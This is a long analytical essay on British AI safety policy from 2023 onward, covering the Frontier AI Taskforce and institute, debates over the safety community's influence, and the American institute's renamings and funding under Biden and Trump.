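Several readers drew the opposite lesson. One wrote that the policies of 2023 had not "just happened", because the wider safety community had put a huge amount of effort into them, and argued that if that effort had succeeded, the community should do more of it. Another agreed and expected industry lobbying against regulation to grow, which would make advocates more necessary.

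Ulrik Horn supported this view with a ranking of think tanks that placed two organisations close to the community, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, above Chatham House on AI. He feared that politicians might pay less attention to AI, or make worse decisions, if such groups lost money or staff. Siebe Rozendal found that the ranking drew on more than 8,100 think tanks and about 12,800 journalists, donors and policymakers, but he was reluctant to rely on it because several little-known institutes had also ranked highly.

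Rozendal's own, better argument was that years of work by effective altruists had made the arguments about existential risk respectable and easy to find, so Bengio and Hinton could read them and speak openly about their fears. The evidence about Sunak's advisers neither confirms nor excludes this indirect influence, since it mostly concerns who spoke to ministers in 2023 rather than where those people got their ideas.

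One reader proposed testing whether worry about extinction had caused the new policies by looking at other governments. If it had, governments in places where few people shared that worry should have done less.

- **China** had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and in 2023 it required companies to check the training data and outputs of generative AI. Concern about existential risk was less influential there, so the reader thought testing models might simply be common sense for a government.
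- **The European Union** had written its AI Act before existential risk became a widely recognised issue.
- **The United States** was different, because important parts of Biden's executive order seemed to reflect fears of catastrophe. Without people who held those fears, the reader expected something closer to the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which concentrated on present harms such as discrimination.

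The reader mistakenly put China's deepfake rules first. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), China began with the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which also protected delivery workers and others scheduled by algorithm. The rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media, came next and required companies to add watermarks and protect the "nation's image". The argument still holds because both sets of rules came before the alarm of 2023.

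The Chinese and European cases support Barnett's claim that governments regulate new technology without help from people who fear extinction. They also support his critics on a narrower point, that governments may regulate AI by default but still need someone to ask them to regulate catastrophic risk. Chinese officials were mainly protecting workers, consumers and the state's control of information, and another reader who linked to a Chinese testing standard warned that it did not concentrate on catastrophic risks.

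China is an imperfect comparison, however. One participant quoted Chinese standards papers from 2018 and 2019 that discussed self-improving algorithms and AI systems threatening humanity's safety. Chinese officials had therefore met some of these ideas before ChatGPT, whether or not they took them from Western researchers.

Barnett accepted much of the criticism. He denied recommending complacency and said people should shift their effort to the problems governments were least likely to solve on their own. By then the disagreement was narrower than it first appeared, but it still mattered to anyone deciding whether to fund another campaign.

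### Success that came too soon

Earlier in 2023, the essay "A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage" had raised a different worry, that the community's outreach had succeeded too early. The writer thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty or thirty, but newspapers were giving the public the impression of an immediate emergency.

In that case, the politicians and scientists who had warned of extinction might look silly by 2028. The writer compared their warnings with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on resource exhaustion that many people later dismissed as a false alarm. But the danger from AI would still be approaching, and leaders who remembered the embarrassment would be harder to persuade when their help mattered most.

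The writer did not regret the outreach, since early agreement might be necessary even if AI developed slowly. The writer advised the safety community to say openly that nobody knew how fast AI would develop, avoid gloating about winning the debate, and prepare for politicians to regret their warnings. The writer also recommended working with researchers who study bias and other present harms, because many of their proposals, including external testing, legal liability and control of powerful technology companies, overlapped with the safety community's.

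One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so people in 2033 were unlikely to think the advocates of 2023 had raised a false alarm. The writer called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader disagreed, expecting the public to enjoy useful and apparently harmless products and to resent the people who had tried to slow them down. A third said AI would also cause visible harm, which would keep the risks in people's minds, citing a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide.

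The essay's argument applied to politicians like Sunak, though it was not specifically about Britain. He had used political capital to address a danger whose worst form might not appear for decades, and his opponents could easily present that effort as a distraction from the economy or the health service.

### Later revisions

Barnett moved further from the advocates after 2023. In April 2024, he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that several of his views made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. He still expected a strong social response, but he now drew a more radical conclusion from it. He wrote that if governments were already likely to regulate too much, his own advocacy could push them even further past the best level.

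This argument depends on the same prediction as Barnett's 2023 essay. If governments lose interest instead, extra advocacy may keep a useful policy alive. A reader could therefore accept his first conclusion, that people should work on the quality of rules, without accepting the second.

By early 2025 some strategists thought events had made much of the thinking of 2023 outdated. One warning to the wider effective altruist community concluded that many existing governance strategies were probably obsolete. It cited Donald Trump's return to the presidency, large investments in data centres, the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and shorter forecasts for the arrival of powerful AI. It also noted that existential risk had largely disappeared from mainstream discussion of AI, which counts against Barnett's expectation of steadily growing concern, at least over about a year.

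Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, concluded less drastically that the mood had changed and would change again. If he was right, it is risky to base a long-term plan on either the enthusiasm of 2023 or the disappointment of 2025. An organisation that can survive several changes of mood may be more valuable than one built to exploit the current mood.

Yudkowsky and Soares still doubted that official attention would be enough. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a head of an AI company who hopes that humanity will rally to deal with dangers he is helping to create. Most politicians seem to assume that technical experts will solve the problem. A summit that brings AI company heads and politicians together could correct these assumptions, or it could make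 each group more confident that the other will handle the dangers.

The news publication Transformer criticised the community's choice of audience in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which argues for a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety and anger about AI into political action. Protests about a future superintelligence, with cautious demands such as asking company heads to pause if everyone else does, attract a limited number of people. The British success of 2023 did not need such a coalition, because a small number of advisers and company heads could reach the prime minister directly. That made it quick but left few voters who would complain if a later government dropped the policy.

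Rob Bensinger of MIRI criticised effective altruists for calculating how to present their views instead of reporting what they believed. He also blamed them for supplying early money and staff to two of the leading AI companies. His complaint is about the movement generally, but it also applies to the softened wording at Bletchley.

### How much can one success teach?

The British case would be more informative if it were one of many, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that a safety community can influence a given government within a year, and guesses 10% before looking at Britain. They can express this guess and their uncertainty about it as a Beta(1,9) distribution, which has a mean of 10% and treats their existing knowledge as equivalent to one success and nine failures.

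Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. After one success in Britain, the distribution becomes Beta(2,9), with an average of 2/11, or about 18%. The estimate has nearly doubled but is still very uncertain, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between about 2.5% and 44.5%.

If people had approached ten governments and only Britain's had acted, counting the nine failures as well would return the estimate to exactly where it started.

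| Cases counted | Distribution | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1,9) | 10% |
| Britain alone | Beta(2,9) | 18% |
| Britain and four failures | Beta(2,13) | 13% |
| Britain and nine failures | Beta(2,18) | 10% |
| Two successes and eight failures | Beta(3,17) | 15% |

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has counted the governments that safety advocates approached in 2023, but the bias they illustrate is real. People wrote about Britain because its government acted. A polite meeting with a minister who then did nothing would rarely produce an essay, so anyone who studies only the British case will overestimate the chance of repeating it.

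The result also depends on what counts as a success. If Biden's executive order counts alongside the Taskforce, two successes in ten attempts give 15%. Britain in 2023 does not count if a success must include a binding law on frontier AI.

How much the British case should change someone's estimate also depends on how much evidence they already had. Someone who had much more evidence for their 10% estimate, equivalent to ten successes and ninety failures, would raise it only to 11/101, or about 11%, after hearing about Britain. Someone who knows little about how governments work should therefore learn more from the British case than an experienced lobbyist would.

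The formula treats the attempts as independent, but they were not. Ministers in different countries read about the same chatbots, heard from some of the same company heads and watched one another. Several successes in 2023 might therefore mostly reflect one unusual year. Failures in a quieter year would be just as poor a guide to how governments will respond the next time there is alarm about AI.

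The calculation also doesn't show who caused the success. The result would be the same whether safety researchers, company heads or Sunak's ambition had moved the British government. Suppose an observer sees an even chance that ministers would have acted without the community. If they would have, the British case is no evidence of how persuasive the community is, so the observer should average 18% with the original 10%, which gives about 14%. The evidence of influence is much stronger for the company heads than for researchers outside industry, so an even chance may overstate the community's influence.

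### Where to work and what to fund

Mowshowitz thought people with the right technical experience should join the Taskforce at once. He considered it their best opportunity, except perhaps founding a large organisation. Hogarth's team was looking for people who had trained or fine-tuned language models, tested them or studied their effects on society. A reader asked whether others could volunteer as translators, event organisers or web developers, but Mowshowitz knew of no way to coordinate such help. On his reading, private donors had less to do than skilled workers, since the state was already paying for the Taskforce.

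Barnett's argument favoured careers in detailed policy design and funding for problems that governments would probably neglect. His main example was value drift, the possibility that the goals of AI systems will move away from human ones over a long period. He also mentioned improving institutions and preventing suffering on an enormous scale. His critics wanted more advocates and continued support for the think tanks that had done the preparatory work. One of them considered a large increase in AI safety funding to be among the most valuable things that were unlikely to happen by default.

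Greg Colbourn thought both sides were aiming too low. In a comment on Barnett's essay, he called it worrying that a moratorium had not been an option at Bletchley. He said people were accepting a risk of catastrophe from advanced AI at least a thousand times higher than they would accept from nuclear power. Anyone who agreed with him had more reason to fund campaigns for a ban than to help the Institute improve its tests.

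The prediction about Labour suggested a cheaper option, building relationships with opposition politicians and permanent officials before an election rather than after. The possibility of a false alarm suggested funding joint work with researchers who study AI's present harms, whose support would be useful if talk of extinction became less popular.

The difference between 10% and 18% could also affect a donor's plans. Someone funding small policy teams in ten capitals would expect one success a year at 10% and nearly two at 18%. Either rate might justify the expense if a success were valuable enough, but a donor who expected every capital to respond like London would probably give up after the first few failures.

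Most of this advice is compatible. Technical staff inside government can improve regulation whether it comes by default or only after a long campaign, so Mowshowitz and Barnett could both have recommended taking such a job. They would have disagreed with their critics mainly over broad public campaigning. Britain is a poor test of such campaigning because the best-documented persuasion in 2023 took place in private meetings.

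## Which conditions were peculiar to British politics?

A donor who hopes to repeat the British result in another country needs to know how much of it depended on conditions that other countries lack. Without some of these conditions, ministers would probably never have held the summit or turned the Taskforce towards catastrophic risk. Other conditions only brought decisions forward by a few months. Any advantage that Canada or France also had in 2023 cannot by itself explain why Britain acted first.

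### Acting without a new law

Sunak did not need Parliament's permission to create the Taskforce, turn it into an institute or invite other governments to Bletchley Park. British prime ministers can reorganise departments with few limits, "unlike in many other countries", according to the Institute for Government's *Machinery of government changes*. A prime minister who creates a department under a new secretary of state must normally lay an order before Parliament afterwards, but the order stands unless MPs object. Sunak did not need an order for the Taskforce because it was a team within an existing department, DSIT. He had created DSIT only in February 2023, when he replaced two departments with three.

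Funding the Taskforce was nearly as simple. Parliament approves departmental budgets, but only ministers can propose new spending, and MPs hardly ever change the totals. The 80-seat majority the Conservatives won in 2019 kept Sunak's budgets and government fairly safe, but a prime minister without a majority could probably have founded the Taskforce too, because Sunak never had to put it to a vote.

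Other countries give their leaders similar powers. In Canada, organising the government is the prime minister's "exclusive personal prerogative" and needs no approval from the cabinet or Parliament, according to the Government of Canada's *Cabinet formation*. Justin Trudeau held that power in 2023 even though his party had no majority. Australia's prime minister and cabinet can also rearrange responsibilities without a new law, as the Parliamentary Education Office's *How are new government departments or agencies created?* explains. Neither country built a comparable testing team or called a world summit on AI that year, which suggests that such powers made the British policy possible without making it likely.

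Formal power does not guarantee speed. An Institute for Government commission concluded in 2024 that Downing Street, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury were "not capable of meeting the challenges" the country faced. Westgarth, in *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, describes a favoured government project that should have passed easily but spent months going back and forth between policy, legal and commercial teams. They asked why there had been no open competition and whether the project broke subsidy rules. Sanchez-Graells had raised similar objections to the way Hogarth began work. The Taskforce still had researchers in place within months, probably because officials knew that the prime minister wanted it.

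### Washington and Brussels

An American president can order agencies to act under existing laws, but only Congress can pass new laws or provide the money. Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose reporting duties on developers. His Commerce Department then put the American AI safety institute inside an existing standards agency. Biden could therefore found an institute almost as quickly as Sunak, but could not easily pay for one of the same size.

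The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists a $10 million budget for the American institute in 2024/25. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* compared £360 million of British government money with about $10 million that year for the American institute. The British figure probably covers several years, so the ratio is unreliable, but the American budget had evidently hardly grown.

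A British prime minister with a majority can normally get a law passed, which an American president often cannot. This was Sunak's clearest advantage over Biden, but he did not use it because he did not want a law on frontier AI. Both leaders therefore left policies that a successor could undo without legislation. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

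The European Union has to get more institutions to agree than Britain does. The European Commission proposes a law, and then the European Parliament and the Council of ministers from the member countries must both accept the same text. The AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and came into force in August 2024. The Commission could set up an AI Office within its own administration, but according to the Centre for Future Generations, that office dates from 29 May 2024, almost seven months after the British institute.

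The EU's slower process gave it a power over American technology companies that Britain did not have. Ciaran Martin pointed out in his essay for the Blavatnik School of Government that the EU had already made these companies' technology comply with rules they disliked.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can set up a testing body | Prime minister | President, within an existing agency | Commission |
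| Who controls new money | Ministers, with routine approval from Parliament | Congress | Council and Parliament |
| Who makes binding law | Parliament, where the prime minister usually has a majority | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Council and Parliament, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Position at the end of 2024 | Well-funded institute without legal powers | Small institute and an executive order | Binding law and an office to enforce part of it |

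### Sunak and his advisers

Another prime minister might well have approved the Taskforce in the form announced in April 2023. Its plans for computing and public services were ordinary industrial policy, and governments wanted a position on AI after ChatGPT's release. The summit and the shift in focus to catastrophic risk depended much more on Sunak. Trudeau could have made the same decisions but did not, and nothing suggests that Sunak's predecessors, Boris Johnson and Liz Truss, would have spent as much time on the subject.

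Sunak was also unusually well placed to approach the companies, because he wanted their business. In June, he told the industry in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) that "the tectonic plates of technology are shifting" and that Britain had to act quickly to remain one of the world's tech capitals. Gill described him as a techno-optimist and noted that he announced £2.5 billion for computing power alongside his warnings in October. If he had seemed hostile to the technology, the companies would probably have been less willing to give early access to unreleased models voluntarily.

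The people around him knew both technology and government. Henry de Zoete, who had brought the AI companies' warnings into Downing Street, led the work on both the summit and the institute. He had been a special adviser in the education department from 2010 to 2013 and joined the Cabinet Office's board in 2020, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Jonathan Black was a former senior official who had negotiated for Britain in the G7, although DIGIT, a technology news site, presented him and Matt Clifford as further recruits from the private sector.

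Leaders elsewhere also have technology advisers, and some of Biden's were worried about the same dangers. Sunak's advisers had an advantage because he could act on a recommendation the same week, without asking Parliament. But their position depended on his staying in office, and de Zoete's job as the prime minister's AI adviser ended in July 2024, the month Sunak lost the election.

### The election and Brexit

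Sunak had to hold a general election by January 2025, and Gill thought he might be hurrying because he wanted a legacy. But Gill believed Sunak's concern was sincere, since the summit was "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner". According to Chris Smyth of The Times, as summarised in The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, Sunak wanted to draw attention to AI's risks, show that Britain had recovered from its turmoil after Brexit, and look like a modern leader who took difficult long-term decisions.

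If the election mattered, it mattered mainly as a deadline. A prime minister with four years left could have held the summit in spring 2024 and used the extra months to settle what "early or priority access" to models meant. This pressure was not peculiar to Britain, because the United States had a presidential election in November 2024.

Brexit could have helped in two ways, by giving ministers a reason to look for a new international role and by freeing them from EU rules. In *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?*, Hardman writes that being at the front of the conversation about AI was partly about Britain's identity outside the EU. The Week's *Rishi Sunak's gambit* quotes Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, who found it "hard not to cringe" at the claim that Britain should lead, but it also presents Brexit as part of the reason Britain might succeed as a watchdog.

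Brexit explains the project better as a motive than as a source of freedom. EU members can fund research and invite foreign leaders, and France hosted the third summit in the series in February 2025. Membership would have limited Britain mainly if the government had wanted its own AI law, which Sunak did not. South Korea and France volunteered to host summits without anything like Brexit to prompt them, so the wish for influence over AI is common among middle powers. Brexit strengthened that wish in the British government and probably made the project more urgent.

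Britain's wish to lead also had diplomatic drawbacks. According to the same edition of The Week, Politico reported that American and European officials found the summit an "irritating distraction" from their own, arguably more substantial, plans. The UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* records that Sunak said in June he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". By the end of the summit, Hardman wrote, he had to acknowledge that Britain would not be leading the world on AI safety and regulation.

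### Jack Clark's case for Britain

Jack Clark published his essay on the Taskforce in July 2023, before the summit. His list of British advantages, including universities, DeepMind and a position between Washington and Brussels, is a useful record of what looked promising at the time. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the Taskforce was supposed to test. He wrote the essay while on paternity leave and warned that it might not reflect Anthropic's views.

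Clark wanted the Taskforce to put almost everything into evaluating frontier models. He thought governments had "a very limited period of time" to build their own expertise, and that otherwise companies would capture their regulators while building ever more powerful systems. He proposed a team of 15 to 20 people: six engineers, five to ten people to build the tests, two project managers, a communications specialist and a full-time leader. Almost any rich country could pay for a team of that size, so Britain's £100 million was not a barrier to others doing the same.

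Clark also advised caution about new rules. He said a taskforce that proposed regulation could "make a ton of enemies" inside government unless the prime minister had approved it, and he did not know whether Sunak would. This supports the view that Sunak's backing mattered more than any formal power the Taskforce had.

Clark thought an API, which lets outsiders send questions to a model on the company's own computers, would be enough for about 90% of the work. This was convenient for Anthropic, since officials would rarely need the model's weights. But British officials came to a similar conclusion. According to TIME, they dropped their request for the weights after the companies refused, having realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

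The idea of Britain as a bridge did less well at first, given the irritation in Washington and Brussels, but it looks better in hindsight. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 article from a Washington think tank, describes the institute as respected in both capitals. The article's writer held a Google public policy fellowship, and the institute depends on Google for access, so a more independent judgement would carry more weight.

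### DeepMind, researchers and spies

Because DeepMind had its headquarters in London, Sunak had a British company head to consult and the Taskforce could recruit specialists locally. CEPA credits recruits from DeepMind and other leading developers with helping the institute win the companies' trust. If DeepMind had been in California, Sunak could still have invited Hassabis, as he did Altman and Amodei, but hiring would have been slower. Local specialists were not enough by themselves, since the United States had more of them and still built a smaller institute.

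Research groups were also physically close to officials. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was arranging to spend one day a week in DSIT before the summit, and she had given Clark comments on his essay. Her organisation also presented the July 2023 paper on regulating frontier models to the prime minister's AI advisers and senior DSIT officials. The paper discussed licences for the most powerful models, but the government introduced none. Being nearby helped the researchers get their ideas heard and saved officials months of searching for experts, but ministers still chose which proposals to adopt.

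London was unusual because AI researchers, officials and a leading developer were all in the city or an hour away by train. Canada has Bengio's institute in Montreal, and Washington has many comparable think tanks, but American developers are on the other side of the country from Congress.

The intelligence services mattered mainly for national security tests, which depend on secret knowledge. In 2026, the New York Times reported that the institute's roughly 100 employees included former intelligence staff. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's top AI officer.

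Herbie Bradley, a Cambridge doctoral student who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that the partnership with the US government was "very robust". CEPA links this to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Canada and Australia therefore have the same connection. Britain could have held the same summit without its security services, but its institute would have been less useful to the Americans and worse at testing AI models for weapons risks.

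### Few opponents at home

The Taskforce had support outside Sunak's party. The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former Labour prime minister, recommended in *A New National Purpose* that the Taskforce report directly to the prime minister and that ministers abolish the AI Council, an older advisory body. The government had a majority, so Labour could not have stopped the project. Cross-party support was more useful for persuading researchers to leave good jobs for a body that might otherwise have closed after the election.

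Business had little reason to object. The CBI (2023), Britain's main business lobby, welcomed Sunak's October speech and his promise not to "rush to regulate". It also asked the government to put equal energy into the everyday use of AI, which it thought could add £38 billion to the economy by 2030.

No British-owned company was selling a leading general-purpose model, so no national champion could complain that the policy helped its foreign rivals. France and Germany had such companies in Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and in November 2023 both governments, together with Italy, resisted strict rules on foundation models in the EU's AI Act. But the EU was proposing legal duties, while Sunak was asking for voluntary cooperation, and even Mistral joined the Bletchley statement on testing. Sunak's policy probably met no such resistance more because he asked for little than because Britain lacked its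 own developers. A British licensing law would have been a much harder test of companies' willingness to cooperate.

### What made action possible

Bradley attributed the institute's success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". He helped to build it, so he knew what mattered from day to day, though he may have been inclined to emphasise what its founders did well. None of these four conditions is unique to Britain. A determined leader in Canada or Australia could have provided the political will, freedom and funding within months, and hired at least a small team.

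The British policy of 2023 probably needed only three things: a prime minister who cared about the danger, enough executive power to act before his term ended, and companies willing to let officials in. The majority, the election, Brexit, DeepMind's location and the local research groups made the policy quicker or better. These other conditions also reinforced one another, so a country without several of them might act too slowly and miss its political opportunity.

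The British case is harder to copy than it appears, because campaigners can draft a plan, train specialists and get to know officials in advance, but they have little control over who becomes prime minister. In a country where the legislature controls spending, they would also have to persuade legislators, whom the government could largely ignore in Britain.

### Why the same conditions limited the result

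A successor's decision was enough to change anything Sunak had created by decision alone. By 2023, later prime ministers had abolished or restructured all three departments that Theresa May set up in 2016. The Institute for Government also found that responsibility for digital policy moves between departments more often than defence or the Treasury. In July 2026, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) referred to a "newly expanded Department for Business, Innovation, Science, and Trade", whose name suggests that ministers had merged DSIT's work into it.

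A law would have made the institute harder to neglect, because repealing the law would have required another vote. Sunak had the majority to pass one, but drafting and debating it would have taken time he wanted for the summit, and the companies might have become less friendly. The question was still open in July 2025, when a minister who was asked about giving the institute statutory powers replied that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

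Britain's dependence on foreign companies was harder to avoid. According to TIME, officials decided after the argument over model weights that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more than pressing them and risking the access they already had. Under a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, so they could not see what officials were looking for. In return, testers would not type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that gave expert help with the first could do the same for the second.

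This was a sensible arrangement between parties that trusted each other, but the companies could still withdraw from it. The New York Times reported in 2026 that the institute's researchers were not told how the leading models were trained. Cavanaugh and Singer were unsure whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, or on what terms, since a few American and Chinese companies were developing it.

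The EU can make compliance a condition of selling to a very large market. Britain could in principle do the same, but a company would find it much easier to delay a British launch than to give up the EU market. Just after the summit, Gill wrote that a flexible alternative to European rules would have less practical influence because Britain was now outside the larger trading bloc. A large British-owned developer would have given ministers more legal control over at least one frontier model, but also a strong commercial reason not to use that control.

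## Which parts of the British approach did other governments adopt?

Most frontier developers are American, so the United States had the legal control over them that Britain lacked. It also announced a safety institute within a week of Sunak announcing Britain's. Three years later the American institute was still testing models, but it had changed its name twice, had no permanent director and had the same budget as when it started. Other governments readily copied the institute and the summits, but few matched Britain's funding. Governments that wrote binding rules on frontier AI had no British model to follow.

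### An American institute announced at Bletchley

The White House announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, while Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, was at Bletchley Park. According to Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023), the institute would lead the government's evaluations of advanced AI as part of the Commerce Department's work under the executive order Biden had signed that week.

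The US AI Safety Institute's planned work was broader than the agenda Sunak had chosen for the summit. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists model testing but also labelling AI-generated content, reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy. British trade unions and campaign groups had complained that Sunak was neglecting such harms. The Americans also planned to work with the British institute from the start.

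Raimondo put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in measurement and had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Unlike Hogarth's team, the American institute had to fit into an agency with established scientific practices and a tight budget. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, did not announce funding for it, of up to $10 million, until March 2024.

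### Paul Christiano and the reported revolt

The United States hired one of the Taskforce's advisers for its own institute. Christiano, who had joined the advisory board in 2023, became the US AI Safety Institute's head of AI safety on 16 April 2024 (Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024)). His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

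He was the only one of the seven leaders named in that announcement who had made his career in the AI safety community. The others included a former manager of defence research programmes, a political scientist from Stanford and an official who had run operations at another part of the Commerce Department. About a third of the people named in Hogarth's progress reports had come from the safety community.

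Even one such appointment met resistance within NIST, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. It reported in March 2024 that staff and scientists had threatened to resign because they feared Christiano's links with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also said managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. British critics had made very similar complaints about the Taskforce.

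The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, but did not say whether they worked at NIST. Ars Technica called the report controversial in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Raimondo made the appointment despite the reported revolt.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order required. But he understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy. They were used to careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. The Taskforce had faced the same scientific problem, but as a new team it had no existing staff to object.

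In December 2023, members of the House science committee from both parties criticised NIST for secrecy and for failing to announce a competition for research grants connected with the US AI Safety Institute. One possible recipient was RAND, a research organisation with ties to effective altruism that was also a Taskforce partner.

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* turned these connections into an accusation. It described a movement of "new age ideologues" who expected AI to become conscious and wipe out humanity, and claimed that RAND had heavily shaped Biden's executive order. The description is a caricature, since the dangers Christiano was hired to test for do not require AI to be conscious. But if the claim about RAND is right, people close to the safety community had an influence on American policy at least as direct as any on record in Britain. The article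 is also an early example of a drawback of that influence, because it gave opponents the names of those involved.

Christiano kept his post through the controversy. He was still head of AI safety in July 2026, eighteen months after Trump replaced the administration that had appointed him, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Two new names under Trump

The institute stayed open after Trump cancelled Biden's executive order in January 2025. It also survived the administration's reported plan to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, although Fortune (2025) had called it "effectively done for" in February because of that plan.

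On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would be the industry's main contact in government. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers, test their models, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign ones and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

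Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Taskforce had also concentrated on the first two, so Washington kept half of the British idea of frontier risk even under a president hostile to Biden's policy. Lutnick did not mention the other half, loss of control over advanced AI, which was easy to leave out of a list of "demonstrable" risks.

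Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Paulo Carvao of Harvard thought the government had moved from reducing long-term risks to putting innovation, speed and competitiveness first (Carvao (2025)).

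The testing continued and Christiano stayed, so MacKenzie was right about the daily work, but Carvao was right about the purpose. When the centre's chief of staff presented its priorities in March 2026, the first were spreading AI through the American economy and helping American AI abroad, followed by competition with China (NIST, 2026). Only the last two, secure deployment and protection from adversaries, were about security. NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, although the renamed group kept a team on chemical and biological security (FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*).

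On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The order kept the old legal definition, so agencies could apply the new term to technology that had not changed, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com article about NASA's efforts to comply. CAISI then changed its name for the second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of the order. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

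### Power without the testers

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

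It had also stopped publishing its assessments. Transformer reported that the administration had halted publication in June, and in August members of Congress began asking why. NIST's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt either came after that date or did not apply to every report.

The US centre's annual budget has been $10 million since 2024. That is about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report. Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The budget ratios may differ because they cover different years or use different exchange rates, but both show that Britain spends far more than the US on testing models that American companies build.

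Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored a bill to give the centre a basis in law and $20 million a year, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June. He thought the centre needed about $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew the right figure. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that more money would help the centre recruit testers who could earn far more in industry (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). If Congress passes the bill, the American centre will have a basis in law, which Sunak never gave the British one.

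In 2026, Trump's government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. No British minister has used comparable power over a frontier model. But Transformer reported that the American centre played only a small part in these decisions, although it had apparently tested one model days before the government forced that model offline. A handful of people close to the president made the decisions. AISI cannot block a release either, but OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in those models. The companies' published documents mention none that the American centre found.

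According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official told the news site The Information in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being nearer the president would bring the centre prominence and funding. The Taskforce had benefited from that kind of access, but the prime minister wanted its tests done, and Hogarth published regular progress reports.

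The American government kept the voluntary testing agreements. In 2026 the centre announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release, building on earlier agreements it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions (CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The Commerce Department then removed the details from its website without explanation.

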